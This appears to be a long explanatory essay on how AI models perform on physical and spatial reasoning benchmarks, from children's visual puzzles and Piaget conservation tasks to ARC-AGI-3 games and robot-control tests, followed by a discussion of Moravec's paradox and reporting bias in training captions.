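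The comparison with children is much rougher than the one with adults. Chen and colleagues gave 20 questions to 20 children at each of four ages (3, 6, 10 and 12), all from one school, in a single 45-minute class. Gemini scored above the average three-year-old and about 20 points below the average six-year-old, a gap of only about four questions. Most of the other models scored below the three-year-olds.

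Extra training helped a little. Chen and colleagues collected 1,400 similar questions and trained a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Its BabyVision score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%. It gained most on completing patterns, where its score on one type of question rose from 23.3% to 45.0%. But its scores fell from 20.0% to 15.0% on mazes and from 12.3% to 3.5% on connecting lines. Chen and colleagues suggest that this training works by encouraging longer reasoning in words, which is of little use for following a curve. The experiment used one small model and a modest set of questions, so it does not show how much a large developer could improve a model with such training.

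A model might also be able to find the route through a maze but be unable to describe it. To test this, Chen and colleagues had three image generators draw their answers onto 280 of the pictures. The best, Nano Banana Pro, was right 18.3% of the time, and none of them solved any of the mazes.

### Pouring, spreading and reshaping

Conservation tasks also require the viewer to keep track of an amount while its appearance changes. Luo, Li and colleagues filmed 192 versions of Piaget's tasks for *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (2026). In each video, someone spreads out a row of coins, moves a straw, pours liquid into a glass of a different shape or flattens a lump of playdough. The models received between 3 and 16 still frames from each video and chose one of three answers: the amounts are the same, the first is larger, or the second is larger.

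In Piaget's tasks the correct answer is always "the same", so a model could get full marks without looking. Luo and colleagues therefore filmed a matching video for each one in which the amount really did change. The experimenter adds a coin while spreading the row, pulls an extendable straw longer, leaves some liquid in the first glass or keeps some playdough in the hand. Six people answered a sample of the questions, and 112 models answered all of them:

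| | Amount unchanged | Amount changed | Both videos in a pair correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.6% | 98.2% | 96.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 43.9% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 35.8% | 33.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.4% | 45.4% | 37.2% |
| InternVL-3.5-1B-MPO | 96.4% | 2.5% | 1.6% |

The last model in the table, a very small one, beats Gemini on the classic task but fails almost completely on the other. It almost always answers "the same". A model that always gave that answer would average 50% over the two kinds of video, and only 19 of the 112 models beat that. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average, 69.1%.

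Someone guessing at random among three answers would get both videos in a pair right only (1/3)² ≈ 11% of the time, so the 33.3% chance level that Luo and colleagues use for pairs is too high. Only three models exceeded 33.3%. Judged against 11%, the leading models did get some information from the pictures, but most of the others did not, since 82 of the 112 got fewer than 10% of the pairs right.

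The models' habit of answering "the same" came mostly from the wording of the question. When the researchers replaced every frame with a blank white image, the 62 models in this experiment still chose "the same" more than 70% of the time. That is the correct answer to the classic tasks, but with the real frames the models answered only about 60% of those tasks correctly, so the pictures made their answers worse.

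Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94% on the classic task and seldom saw a change where there was none, but it usually missed a real change in the matching videos. Young children make the opposite mistake. The 94% score therefore does not reflect the understanding of a child of seven or older.

Giving the models more frames did not reliably help, and for coins and straws, instructing them to describe the events before answering made them less accurate. Luo and colleagues also examined the internal processing of a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct. When it wrongly answered "the same", it had given more weight to the first frame, and less to later ones, than when it correctly reported a change. It was also more confident in these wrong answers than in its correct ones. This suggests that the model relied on the starting amount and did not update it, though the analysis covers only this model.

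The paper's title says that such models "cannot reason" about physical change, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. A model that overlooked the extra coin and concluded that the rows were equal would have reasoned correctly from what it detected. The leading models in the study also date from 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

Another test from 2025, Meta's IntPhys 2, applies the violation-of-expectation method from infant research to computer-generated video. Models have to tell possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing behind a screen or passing through a solid barrier. When the test was released, most models did no better than the 50% expected from guessing, while people were nearly always right. These scores, too, come from an earlier generation of models.

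### Inferring what a picture does not show

Humanity's Sixth Sense, the October 2026 benchmark that includes the falling "T", is a harder test and was run on newer models. It has 522 questions, 288 about photographs and 234 about video clips. In one, the viewer judges whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. In another, the viewer watches someone switch a track by hand and works out the result. Guo and colleagues excluded questions that need specialist knowledge or calculation. They also excluded any question that a viewer could answer by enlarging part of the picture, because they wanted to test inference rather than eyesight.

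Only 15% of the 3,466 questions that people wrote for the benchmark passed three rounds of review, and reviewers had to agree unanimously on the answer. This requirement raises the human score because it removed questions that people disagree on. But the selection rules did not favour questions that models get wrong, which makes the scores easier to interpret than those on Humanity's First Exam.

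Twenty people answered 93.1% of the questions correctly. They were unsure about 63 of the 522 questions but still answered 85.7% of those correctly. GPT-6 Astra had the best score of 25 models, at 53.6%, plus or minus about four points. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 46.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 44.6%, and most models scored below 40%.

When Guo and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the questions without the pictures, its score fell to 6.6%. It answered only four of the 522 questions correctly in all three attempts, so its other correct answers were mostly lucky guesses. In the conservation study, by contrast, models could do well on half of the videos without seeing them.

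The physical and spatial category has 176 questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% on it, the same as its overall score, and people scored 94.9%. A second category, on time and cause, includes predicting where things will go and explaining what makes them move. The model scored 58.2% on it and people scored 97.0%. The model's weakest category was social understanding, where it scored 46.1% and people scored 89.1%, so its difficulty with pictures extends beyond physics.

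A breakdown by type of question shows how differently the leading models do. These figures come from a single attempt at each question:

| What the viewer must work out | Questions | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objects, weights and forces | 58 | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| What is visible from another position | 50 | 44% | 40% | 38% |
| Whether things fit or work together | 41 | 56% | 56% | 34% |
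| What a person or object can reach | 27 | 22% | 59% | 52% |
| What will happen next | 51 | 53% | 43% | 39% |
| What is causing a movement | 33 | 61% | 45% | 39% |

GPT-6 Astra, the best model overall, did far worse than the other two on questions about what is within reach, a weakness that a single score for physical reasoning would hide. The gap between 22% and 59% is unlikely to be due to chance alone, since on 27 questions it is the difference between six correct answers and sixteen.

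More reasoning time did not help on those questions either. GPT-6 Astra scored 22% on them at both its medium and maximum settings. On questions about what had happened before a picture was taken, its score fell from 64% at the high setting to 50% at the next setting up. Guo and colleagues take such drops as a sign that these questions mainly require something other than deliberation. But the model tried only 50 questions of this type, once each, so some of the drop may be due to chance.

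Models may do worse than people on video partly because they receive less information. Many received only stills, shrunk to 768 pixels on the longer side. When Guo and colleagues raised the limit on the number of stills from 10 to 500, GPT-6 Astra's score on video rose by 17.9 points. On photographs, GPT-6 Astra scored 55.6% and people scored 94.1%. Poor input cannot explain that gap, because the models normally received photographs at full size.

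### What went wrong in the answers

Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models by cause. They attributed 53% to perception, 41% to inference about things the picture does not show and 5% to faulty logic. The perception errors consisted of:

- mistaking an object, a person or a person's role (20% of all errors)
- misjudging which way something faces (12%)
- misjudging size or fit (12%)
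- treating things that overlap in the picture as aligned in space (9%)

The boundary between the first two causes is not sharp. The most common single error, at 21%, was missing a decisive visual clue. Guo and colleagues count it under inference about the unseen, but overlooking a clue in plain view is arguably a failure of perception. If these errors were counted as perception, it would account for about 74% and inference for about 20%. Errors about size and fit, which are counted as perception, could instead be counted as reasoning, since judging whether a van fits a gap takes some spatial reasoning. The share for logic is small partly because the benchmark has no questions that need long deductions.

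The causes of error vary with the type of question. When models wrongly predicted what would happen next, the most common cause, at 42%, was misreading which way something was facing. Mistakes about size accounted for 62% of the errors on questions about fit and 56% on questions about reach. A model that misreads a car as facing left will predict that it drives off to the left, which is sound physical reasoning from a misread picture.

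Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. When at least five models got a question wrong, typically 80% of those models failed for the same reason. Users therefore can't expect to catch these errors by asking a second model.

Guo and colleagues then let four models use tools on 388 of the questions, so they could enlarge parts of a picture or re-examine a video. In Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, Claude Opus 5 rose from 30.8% to 51.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 from 41.2% to 57.7%. OpenAI's harness, Codex, added only 4.9 points for one model and 7.5 for the other, but GPT-6 Astra had the best result, 59.3%. The Claude models typically took 57 to 72 steps per question, compared with 14 to 18 for the models in Codex.

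With tools, the models missed fewer clues (110 instead of 154) and mistook fewer objects or roles (147 instead of 181). But they still treated overlap as alignment 101 times, compared with 102 without tools. Enlarging a photograph makes a small sign easier to read but adds no information about how far away it is. People can judge distance in the same photographs from cues such as perspective, shadows and the usual sizes of things, but the models don't use these cues well enough. Scores on questions about reach, which depend on depth, rose by only 4.8 points.

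### Near-human scores on other visual tests

Scores on the same benchmark are rising fast. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, scored 26.3% on the physical and spatial questions. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored twice that. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus (4.8, 5 and 5.5) scored 26.5%, 35.0% and 44.9%.

A broader study published that September gives an even more favourable picture. Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, tested GPT-6 Astra and five other models on 55 benchmarks, which they grouped into 34 capabilities. Human scores were available for some of them:

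| Capability | GPT-6 Astra | Best other model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0 | 89.1 | 95.8 |
| Spatial reasoning in three dimensions or from several views | 89.6 | 77.2 | 94.1 |
| Telling very similar things apart | 86.1 | 77.0 | 96.5 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 80.3 | 94.0 |
| Finding a described object in a 3D scene | 73.8 | 63.1 | 95.0 |
| Understanding video | 74.3 | 75.6 | 82.6 |
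| Mathematics in pictures | 92.5 | 82.3 | 78.7 |

GPT-6 Astra and people are effectively tied in two-dimensional spatial reasoning. The model scores 0.2 higher, but Rasheed and colleagues took the human scores from the original benchmarks, whose makers tested different groups of people, so a difference that small is not meaningful. The model does much better than people in mathematics and much worse at finding objects in a 3D scene.

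BabyVision is one of the 55 benchmarks, but Rasheed and colleagues combined it with others and give no separate score. Their results for related skills suggest that the best models now score well above January's 49.7%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview got 46.2% on BabyVision's questions about telling similar things apart, compared with the 86.1 in the table. That score comes from a different mixture of questions, so the difference does not measure the improvement exactly.

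GPT-6 Astra did worse when it had to measure a scene and not just interpret it. When it estimated the distance to each part of a scene, its error was 0.63, compared with 0.44 for a program built for that purpose. When it reconstructed a scene in three dimensions from several views, its error was about 2.3 times that of a specialist program. The model is therefore poor at measuring distance by the standards of dedicated software. Neither result compares it with people, who also can't look at a room and give the distance to every point in it, so the results do not show that it falls short of ordinary human ability.

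Higher reasoning settings improved some of the spatial results, at up to 13 times the cost of the lowest setting. This suggests that deliberation can help with spatial judgement. The benefit may depend on the task, since a model can work through a puzzle about a diagram in steps, whereas judging at a glance whether a bag is within someone's reach is harder to break down.

### Why the same model scores 96 and 54

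GPT-6 Astra matched people on one set of spatial tests in September and trailed them by 41 points on another in October. The scoring rules explain only part of the difference. Many of the 55 benchmarks are wholly or partly multiple choice, while Humanity's Sixth Sense requires an answer in the model's own words. Suppose GPT-6 Astra could solve 53.6% of some questions and guessed the rest from four options. Its expected score would be

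0.536 + 0.464 × 0.25 ≈ 0.65,

which is still far below 96%. Options can also help a model by ruling out its first idea, so the true effect may be larger than guessing alone.

Humanity's Sixth Sense also gives no credit for partly correct answers. This rule makes no difference on the 71.5% of its questions that have only one required point. Even if we counted all the remaining questions as correct, GPT-6 Astra could have scored at most 53.6 + 28.5 = 82.1%, while people scored 93.1% when they too had to answer in their own words.

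The content of the questions matters more. In most visual benchmarks, the model either finds the answer in the picture or uses facts from the picture in a calculation, so a sufficiently complete description in words could replace the picture. Guo and colleagues deliberately rejected most questions of this kind. They kept those that require the viewer to imagine the scene from another position, judge an unmarked distance, or infer what happened before or after the picture. A model that excels at spatial puzzles on a flat page can therefore still be mediocre at judging a street scene.

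Both studies also found that the weakness is in judging depth. In the September results, GPT-6 Astra matches people in two dimensions but trails them in three, and its estimates of distance are imprecise. In the October results, the errors that tools fail to fix are about depth. The older studies partly support this finding, since counting partly hidden blocks was among the worst tasks in BabyVision. But researchers have also found visual weaknesses that don't involve depth, such as difficulty following a tangled line.

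### Failing to see and failing to reason

Researchers can check whether a model has misread a picture or misunderstood the physics by supplying the facts in words and asking the same question. For the store sign, they would state that the stop sign stands several metres to one side of the "T" and ask whether the falling letter would hit it. If the model then answers correctly, it had misread the picture. They can also ask only about what is visible, such as whether the stop sign is directly below the letter.

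Luo and colleagues did something close to this with 12 of their models, giving them written descriptions of the videos, either alone or along with the frames. The results stayed unbalanced. For coins and straws the models still favoured "the same", and for liquid and playdough they switched to favouring "different". Adding an explanation of conservation to the question did not help. This is the best evidence that some of the failure lies in reasoning, but it is not conclusive, because a language model wrote the descriptions and may have left out the detail that mattered, such as the liquid still in the first glass.

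Most of the evidence suggests that newer models' errors come from misreading the picture. GPT-6 Astra did about as well as people on the text questions of SimpleBench, but far worse than people on the physical and spatial questions of Humanity's Sixth Sense. The questions are different, so we can't attribute the whole gap to vision, but a model with no grasp of everyday physics should have done badly on both. The labelled errors, the gains from a second look, and the large share of visual mistakes on Humanity's First Exam are also consistent with this.

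The remaining mistakes involve more than failing to see, though. With the store sign, GPT-6 Astra identified the objects and knew how things fall, but it failed to work out from a flat photograph how the objects were arranged in depth. Neither a clearer view of the picture nor more knowledge of physics would have corrected this.

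## Physical and spatial tasks that require acting

GPT-6 Astra had to judge from a single photograph where the falling "T" would land. Someone standing outside the store could step to the side and see that the stop sign was not underneath the letter. A person or program that can act (an agent, in AI research) chooses what to look at, learns how things behave by trying them, and can correct a mistake if it notices in time.

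Correcting mistakes matters because most physical jobs have several steps. Suppose a job has five steps and a robot has a 90% chance of getting each one right. If a single mistake ruins the job, the robot will finish it 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time. If the robot notices each mistake and can try that step once more, its chance of getting each step right rises to 1 − 0.1² = 99%, and it will finish the job 0.99⁵ ≈ 95% of the time.

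Acting is also difficult because an agent has to find out what is relevant, whereas a question about a picture comes with the relevant scene. Princeton's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* describes BuilderBench, a test in which models learn to build things from blocks. The strongest models of March 2026 struggled with its hard tasks, and the researchers suspect that the main obstacle is exploration, or working out what to try.

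### Children and models in the same arena

One way to give children and models the same task is to put both in the same virtual world. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) did this with Animal-AI, a simulated three-dimensional arena for experiments from animal psychology. The player collects green and yellow balls while avoiding red balls and red zones. In an earlier study, 59 children aged 6 to 10 had played 40 Animal-AI tasks, four from each of ten levels. Level 1 requires only reaching a reward, level 3 adds walls and ramps, level 8 tests memory for objects that have gone out of sight, and level 10 involves using objects as tools.

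Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro each tried every task three times. They completed some tasks in levels 1 and 2, had occasional successes in levels 5, 6 and 8, and otherwise scored close to zero on the later levels. The children did better at every level. Because the children had watched a two-minute introductory video, Mecattaf and colleagues also gave the models a worked example for the first three levels. This made little difference overall, though GPT-4o's score on level 3 rose to the lower end of the children's range.

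The models had much worse controls than the children, who could adjust their course at every moment. A model had to write a short script, such as an instruction to turn 180 degrees, and saw only one picture after the script had run. If the reward was 90 degrees to its right, the model could turn past without seeing it. Models often aimed almost correctly at a ball and narrowly missed it. They could write only 30 scripts per task and began each task with no memory of the others, while the children could learn from one task to the next. The scores do not show whether a model that failed a task in level 8 forgot the hidden ball or merely failed to steer to it.

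### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3*, published in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, introduced a set of 135 small video games. Each move is a key press or a click, which avoids the problem of steering. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares, and nothing changes until the player moves. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The games draw only on core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist and that things fall, and they contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go".

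Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. When the foundation reports that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that each game was solved by at least two people, though a typical person would not solve them all.

A model's score depends on how many moves it needs. If it completes a level in a moves, and a middling human solver took h, it earns

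level score = min(1.15, h/a)².

Taking twice as many moves as the person earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first level contributes one fifteenth of the score and the last contributes a third.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at launch, 0.50%. A model that completed only the first level of every five-level game, as efficiently as the human solver, would have earned 6.7%. But Opus 4.6 could read the grid and choose legal moves. In one game, it scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had built around three other games. In another, it scored 0% with or without that harness. The foundation concluded that strategies people build into a harness do not carry over reliably to new games, and it excluded such harnesses from its official scores.

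Part of the difficulty was keeping track of what had already happened. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes an untrained program that kept a map of the game's states and explored them systematically. On a preview version of the benchmark, it solved a median of 30 of 52 levels, far more than agents based on frontier language models.

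### What a model remembers between moves

By the end of July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, according to Noqta, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders, attributes much of GPT-5.6 Sol's trouble to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model then had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once this record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

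Bigio and Sanders changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and replacing deletion with compaction, which summarises a conversation when it gets too long. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Bigio and Sanders estimate that the average human tester scored 48%.

GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its results on 55 private games with two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's internal reasoning between moves and compacts long conversations.

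| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

GPT-6 Astra also used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. That figure must come from runs with the adapter, because a model that efficient would have scored above 62.7%. ARC Prize observed that the model wrote the rules of each unfamiliar game as compact logical statements in its own shorthand and used them to plan.

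The adapter contains no strategy for the games, unlike the harness that took Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1%. The model itself can work out rules and plan moves, but it can use that skill fully over a long game only if the surrounding software preserves what it has learned. People can use their own memory during the test, so the adapter gives a fairer comparison with them. The standard harness also tests whether a model can write down everything it will need later, and GPT-6 Astra seems to have left some of it out. More reasoning effort helped GPT-6 Astra a great deal with the standard harness and hardly at all with the adapter, as one would expect if much of that effort went into rediscovering what it had already learned.

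Much of the adapter's advantage probably comes from a fuller record of the game, not only from saving long chains of thought. GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to none (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*), and at that setting it would have had little private reasoning to save.

News reports, including some from Constantin's own outlet, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the standard harness. When both models used the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large gain for two models released two months apart.

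Training on similar games could explain some of this rise. The foundation believes developers had, deliberately or not, trained their models on a great deal of material like its two earlier benchmarks. For example, Gemini 3 used the correct colour code for those puzzles in its reasoning although nobody had given it the code. The foundation made ARC-AGI-3's private games different from its public ones to make such training less useful, but the training could still have helped.

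The ARC-AGI-3 games are also abstract. The model receives each screen as text, nothing moves until it acts, and it never has to estimate distances. Despite its near-perfect score on these games, GPT-6 Astra did far worse than people on the physical and spatial questions in Humanity's Sixth Sense, which use photographs and video of real scenes.

### Passing the butter

In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of a real robot. They chose one with wheels and a camera but no arms, so they could test planning and common sense without the difficulty of controlling a hand. The model could tell the robot to drive, rotate, take a photograph, go to a point on a map or send a message. The full job was to collect butter from the kitchen and deliver it to someone in another part of the building. Five other tasks tested parts of this job separately, and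 each model tried every task five times.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average of six models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| Work out which one holds the butter | 40% | 43% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient confirms pick-up | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| Plan a route in short stages | 40% | 20% | 100% |
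| Do the whole job | 40% | 27% | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model, averaging 40%. Three human operators, who drove the same robot through a web page and did not know the tasks or the building in advance, averaged 95%. Their success rules out the robot's hardware as the main cause of the models' failures. But two of the tasks depend on social understanding, so the 55-point gap does not measure physical reasoning alone.

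The route-planning task limited each move to four metres, so the models had to divide a longer journey into stages. They repeatedly chose points on a straight line to the kitchen and ignored the walls. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 60%, but Sharrock and colleagues attribute this to luck, because after enough failed attempts the robot would drift around a corner and end up close to the kitchen.

Claude Opus 4.1 also lost track of which way the robot was facing while looking for the butter, although it had interpreted the scene well enough. It picked out the right bag as the likely one, then turned the robot too far when it rotated 45 degrees to the right for a better view. It then turned 90 degrees to the left twice, wrote "I'm lost!" and abandoned the task.

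Some robots went down stairs because the model controlling them showed poor judgement or poor control. One model deliberately drove down the stairs and began to avoid them only after the researchers told it that the robot had wheels. Another time, a model recognised the danger and moved closer to photograph the stairs as a warning, but it controlled the robot so poorly that it drove off the edge.

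### Judgement, control and speed

Researchers can separate these causes by removing one difficulty at a time. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Anthropic and other companies on simulated robots and a real robot dog, with several kinds of control.

Balancing a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands per second, but the models Berman and colleagues tested could issue only one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. The researchers therefore paused the simulation whenever a model was generating its next command. Even so, no model got a humanoid robot to stand up from the floor. With a robot arm, which doesn't have to balance, the best model completed only 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. Slowness would have ruined many of these attempts in real time, but the pauses rule it out as the cause of these failures.

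In one follow-up test, the researchers let the model place a cursor on the picture from the gripper's camera to get the identity and distance of the object there. This raised Claude Mythos Preview's success from 6% to 32% on ten of the kitchen tasks, with the same arm and the same commands. Much of the original failure therefore came from a lack of exact information about where things were. Colouring the whole picture by depth made little difference, so a specific measurement helped the model more than another image to interpret.

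The task is also easier when a separate program, trained to move the robot's legs, does the walking and the model only chooses a speed and direction. The best average over 11 navigation tasks was 54 out of 100. A compass reading improved every model's results, and Berman and colleagues conclude that the main problem was keeping track of where the robot was. On the real robot dog, no model completed a loop of the office corridors. Some missed the opening where they had to turn, and others proceeded as if they had already turned.

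In two other failures on the real robot, the model recognised an object but was wrong about where it was, as with the falling "T". Claude Opus 4.6 judged that a small trash can was safely off to the left and walked the robot into it. Grok 4.1 Fast detected its target's reflection in a glass door and steered the robot towards the door.

On simple control tasks, such as balancing a pendulum, most models did about equally well on their first attempts, but the later Claude models improved much more when they tried again. But on a long course that they had to plan in advance, the two strongest Claude models failed every time, even after 20 practice runs.

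### Robots in autumn 2026

Models have improved quickly at controlling robots since then. Soon after GPT-6 Astra's release, an OpenAI employee had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a robot arm that cost about $150, and the result was very good after five iterations, according to Williams (2026) in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. In another test, reported in 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20. Both tasks require moving an object to a visible place, but the slot leaves far less room for error. When the model tried to control a four-legged robot's walking directly, at 50 commands per second, it was too slow, and the run lasted five seconds.

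A larger test on real robots came from the company XDOF. Its benchmark, Ember-0, has 16 tasks for a two-armed robot, such as pulling a towel to bring a distant toy within reach or tilting a tray so that a ball rolls into a bowl. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, in 41.2%. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. With 30 attempts at each task, chance cannot plausibly explain a rise this large.

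Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduced AA-Robotics-Sim on 25 November. A month earlier, the company had previewed AA-Robotics, a similar test with physical robot arms. In the simulated version, the model controls a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. It practises each of ten tasks five times and may keep only the notes and code it writes. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes, each with a different room, lighting and layout.

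GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100, including credit for partial success, and fully succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 57.5 and 43 full successes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. Every model always walked the robot to its goal without moving a package. But the models put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 combined attempts, and none of them got a single item of laundry into the washing machine.

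Loading a washing machine takes less thought than finding checkmate, another of the ten tasks, so the laundry failures probably come from difficulty handling cloth rather than from misunderstanding the job. Cloth changes shape when the robot grips it, whereas piano keys and abacus beads move in only one way. Success rates alone cannot prove this explanation. A person operating the same robot would provide a useful check, as the human drivers did in Butter-Bench.

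General-purpose models now compete with programs built for robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that language models hold the first two places in the company's index of robot-control systems. Across five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks the best system can do in at least four of every five attempts rose from 25% in August 2026 to 43% in November. Playground adds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

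AI's strengths are uneven in physical tasks too. In RoboColiseum, a simulated test from October described in 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, the leading language models beat specialised robot programs at understanding space and following instructions, but all four did worse than the best specialised program at general handling tasks, such as opening doors and pouring.

Memory and feedback both affected results in RoboColiseum, as memory did in ARC-AGI-3. When the organisers stopped reporting how far each movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6. In a small test of putting blocks into a box, the complete system succeeded with all four layouts, while a version with no record of its earlier actions succeeded with only two. In both failures, GPT-6 Astra picked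 up the block and then repeated the same unsuccessful movement.

One RoboColiseum task was to lift a cooking pot with both hands. A model recognised the pot but gripped it awkwardly and failed. When instructed to hold the handles, it lifted the pot steadily. The article concludes that such models lack physical common sense. The hint did supply a piece of common sense, and the arms and controls cannot have caused the failure because they had not changed. But the model may have known what handles are for and not used that knowledge, just as Claude Opus 4.7 voted to walk to the car wash before considering where the car was.

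## Why expert knowledge and physical sense can come apart

In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, while frontier models could still rarely get a dish into a dishwasher rack. Contrasts like this have four common explanations. One is that people misjudge which tasks are hard. The other three concern how developers build the models: what the training data leave out, which answers a computer can check, and how a model converts a picture into something it can reason about. More than one explanation can be true, but they imply different remedies, so experiments can partly separate them.

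### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec noted in 1988 that computers could play checkers or take intelligence tests as well as adults, yet lacked a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* quotes a passage in which he attributed the gap to evolution. Animals have had about a billion years to get good at sensing and moving, and people do both so well that they don't notice the effort. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. On this view, it feels hard because people are still bad at it, and a computer may need little processing power to do better than they do.

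Chess is the usual example. Magnus Carlsen plays it much better than almost everyone else, but *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) points out that playing far better than any human is not computationally difficult.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, thinks the evolutionary explanation needs refining. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, while the brain has around 100 trillion connections. Genes therefore can't specify the strength of each connection, and evolution must have worked mostly on the brain's layout and the way it learns. Erdil expects the brain to have its biggest advantage over AI in skills that are both ancient and important for survival. Nearly everyone is good at these skills, which is why they look easy. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that AI should take over a task sooner if there is a wider gap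 between a typical person and the best people after equal training. In December 2024 he expected AI to take over the abstract parts of mathematics and software engineering early, and the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons later.

He was right about mathematics. But *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that nobody has tested the general claim, and that it seems true because of the tasks researchers choose to discuss. Measuring the brightness of an image is easy for both people and computers, and predicting stock prices is hard for both. Researchers find the first kind of task uninteresting and the second hopeless, so they mostly discuss tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other.

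*Artificial Effort* (2026) supports part of this criticism. Across 23 models, average accuracy was 100% on addition, which economists use in experiments as a demanding task. The models had trouble counting the zeros in a large grid, which takes people little thought. Those two results fit the paradox, but the models also had trouble with Sudoku, which people find hard. Tasks that take people more effort don't seem to be reliably harder for AI, or reliably easier.

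The history of computer vision is also a problem for the evolutionary explanation. Object recognition was a standard example of an ancient skill that machines lacked, until deep learning on graphics chips suddenly improved it around 2012. If evolutionary age matters in itself, machines should be worse at older skills than at newer ones even when developers have equally good data and rewards for both. Failures at children's tasks are not enough to show this, because the other three explanations predict them too, yet *KidVis* (2026) treats failures on elementary visual tasks as confirming Moravec's paradox.

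### What people leave unsaid

People usually write down what their readers may not know. Textbooks explain tax law and organic chemistry at length, but few people have had reason to write that a car must be at the car wash to be washed. Researchers call this reporting bias. For example, the phrase "people murder" is more likely to appear in text than "people breathe", even though breathing is far more common.

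Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, looked for the same bias in the captions that teach models to connect pictures with words. Someone who posts a photograph of a cat and a dog seldom mentions which is on the left, and the caption to a picture of a boy throwing a ball won't add that the ball will come down. Kamath and colleagues searched training collections for words that express four kinds of information, then checked samples by hand to exclude phrases such as "right of way". They estimated how many entries really contained each kind in LAION, a huge collection of captioned images from the web, and in the training data of Molmo, an open model:

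| Information | LAION | Molmo's training data |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| Number of objects | 1.7% | 16.8% |
| What is absent or untrue | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| Before and after | 0.2% | 0.3% |

By comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION's captions. Even 0.1% of a collection that size is about two million captions, so a model might still learn from captions that rare. Kamath and colleagues therefore tested models on these four skills and found that open models averaged 54 points below people. Larger models and larger training sets did not solve the problem. Adding captions translated from other languages didn't either, because people who speak those languages also leave out obvious details.

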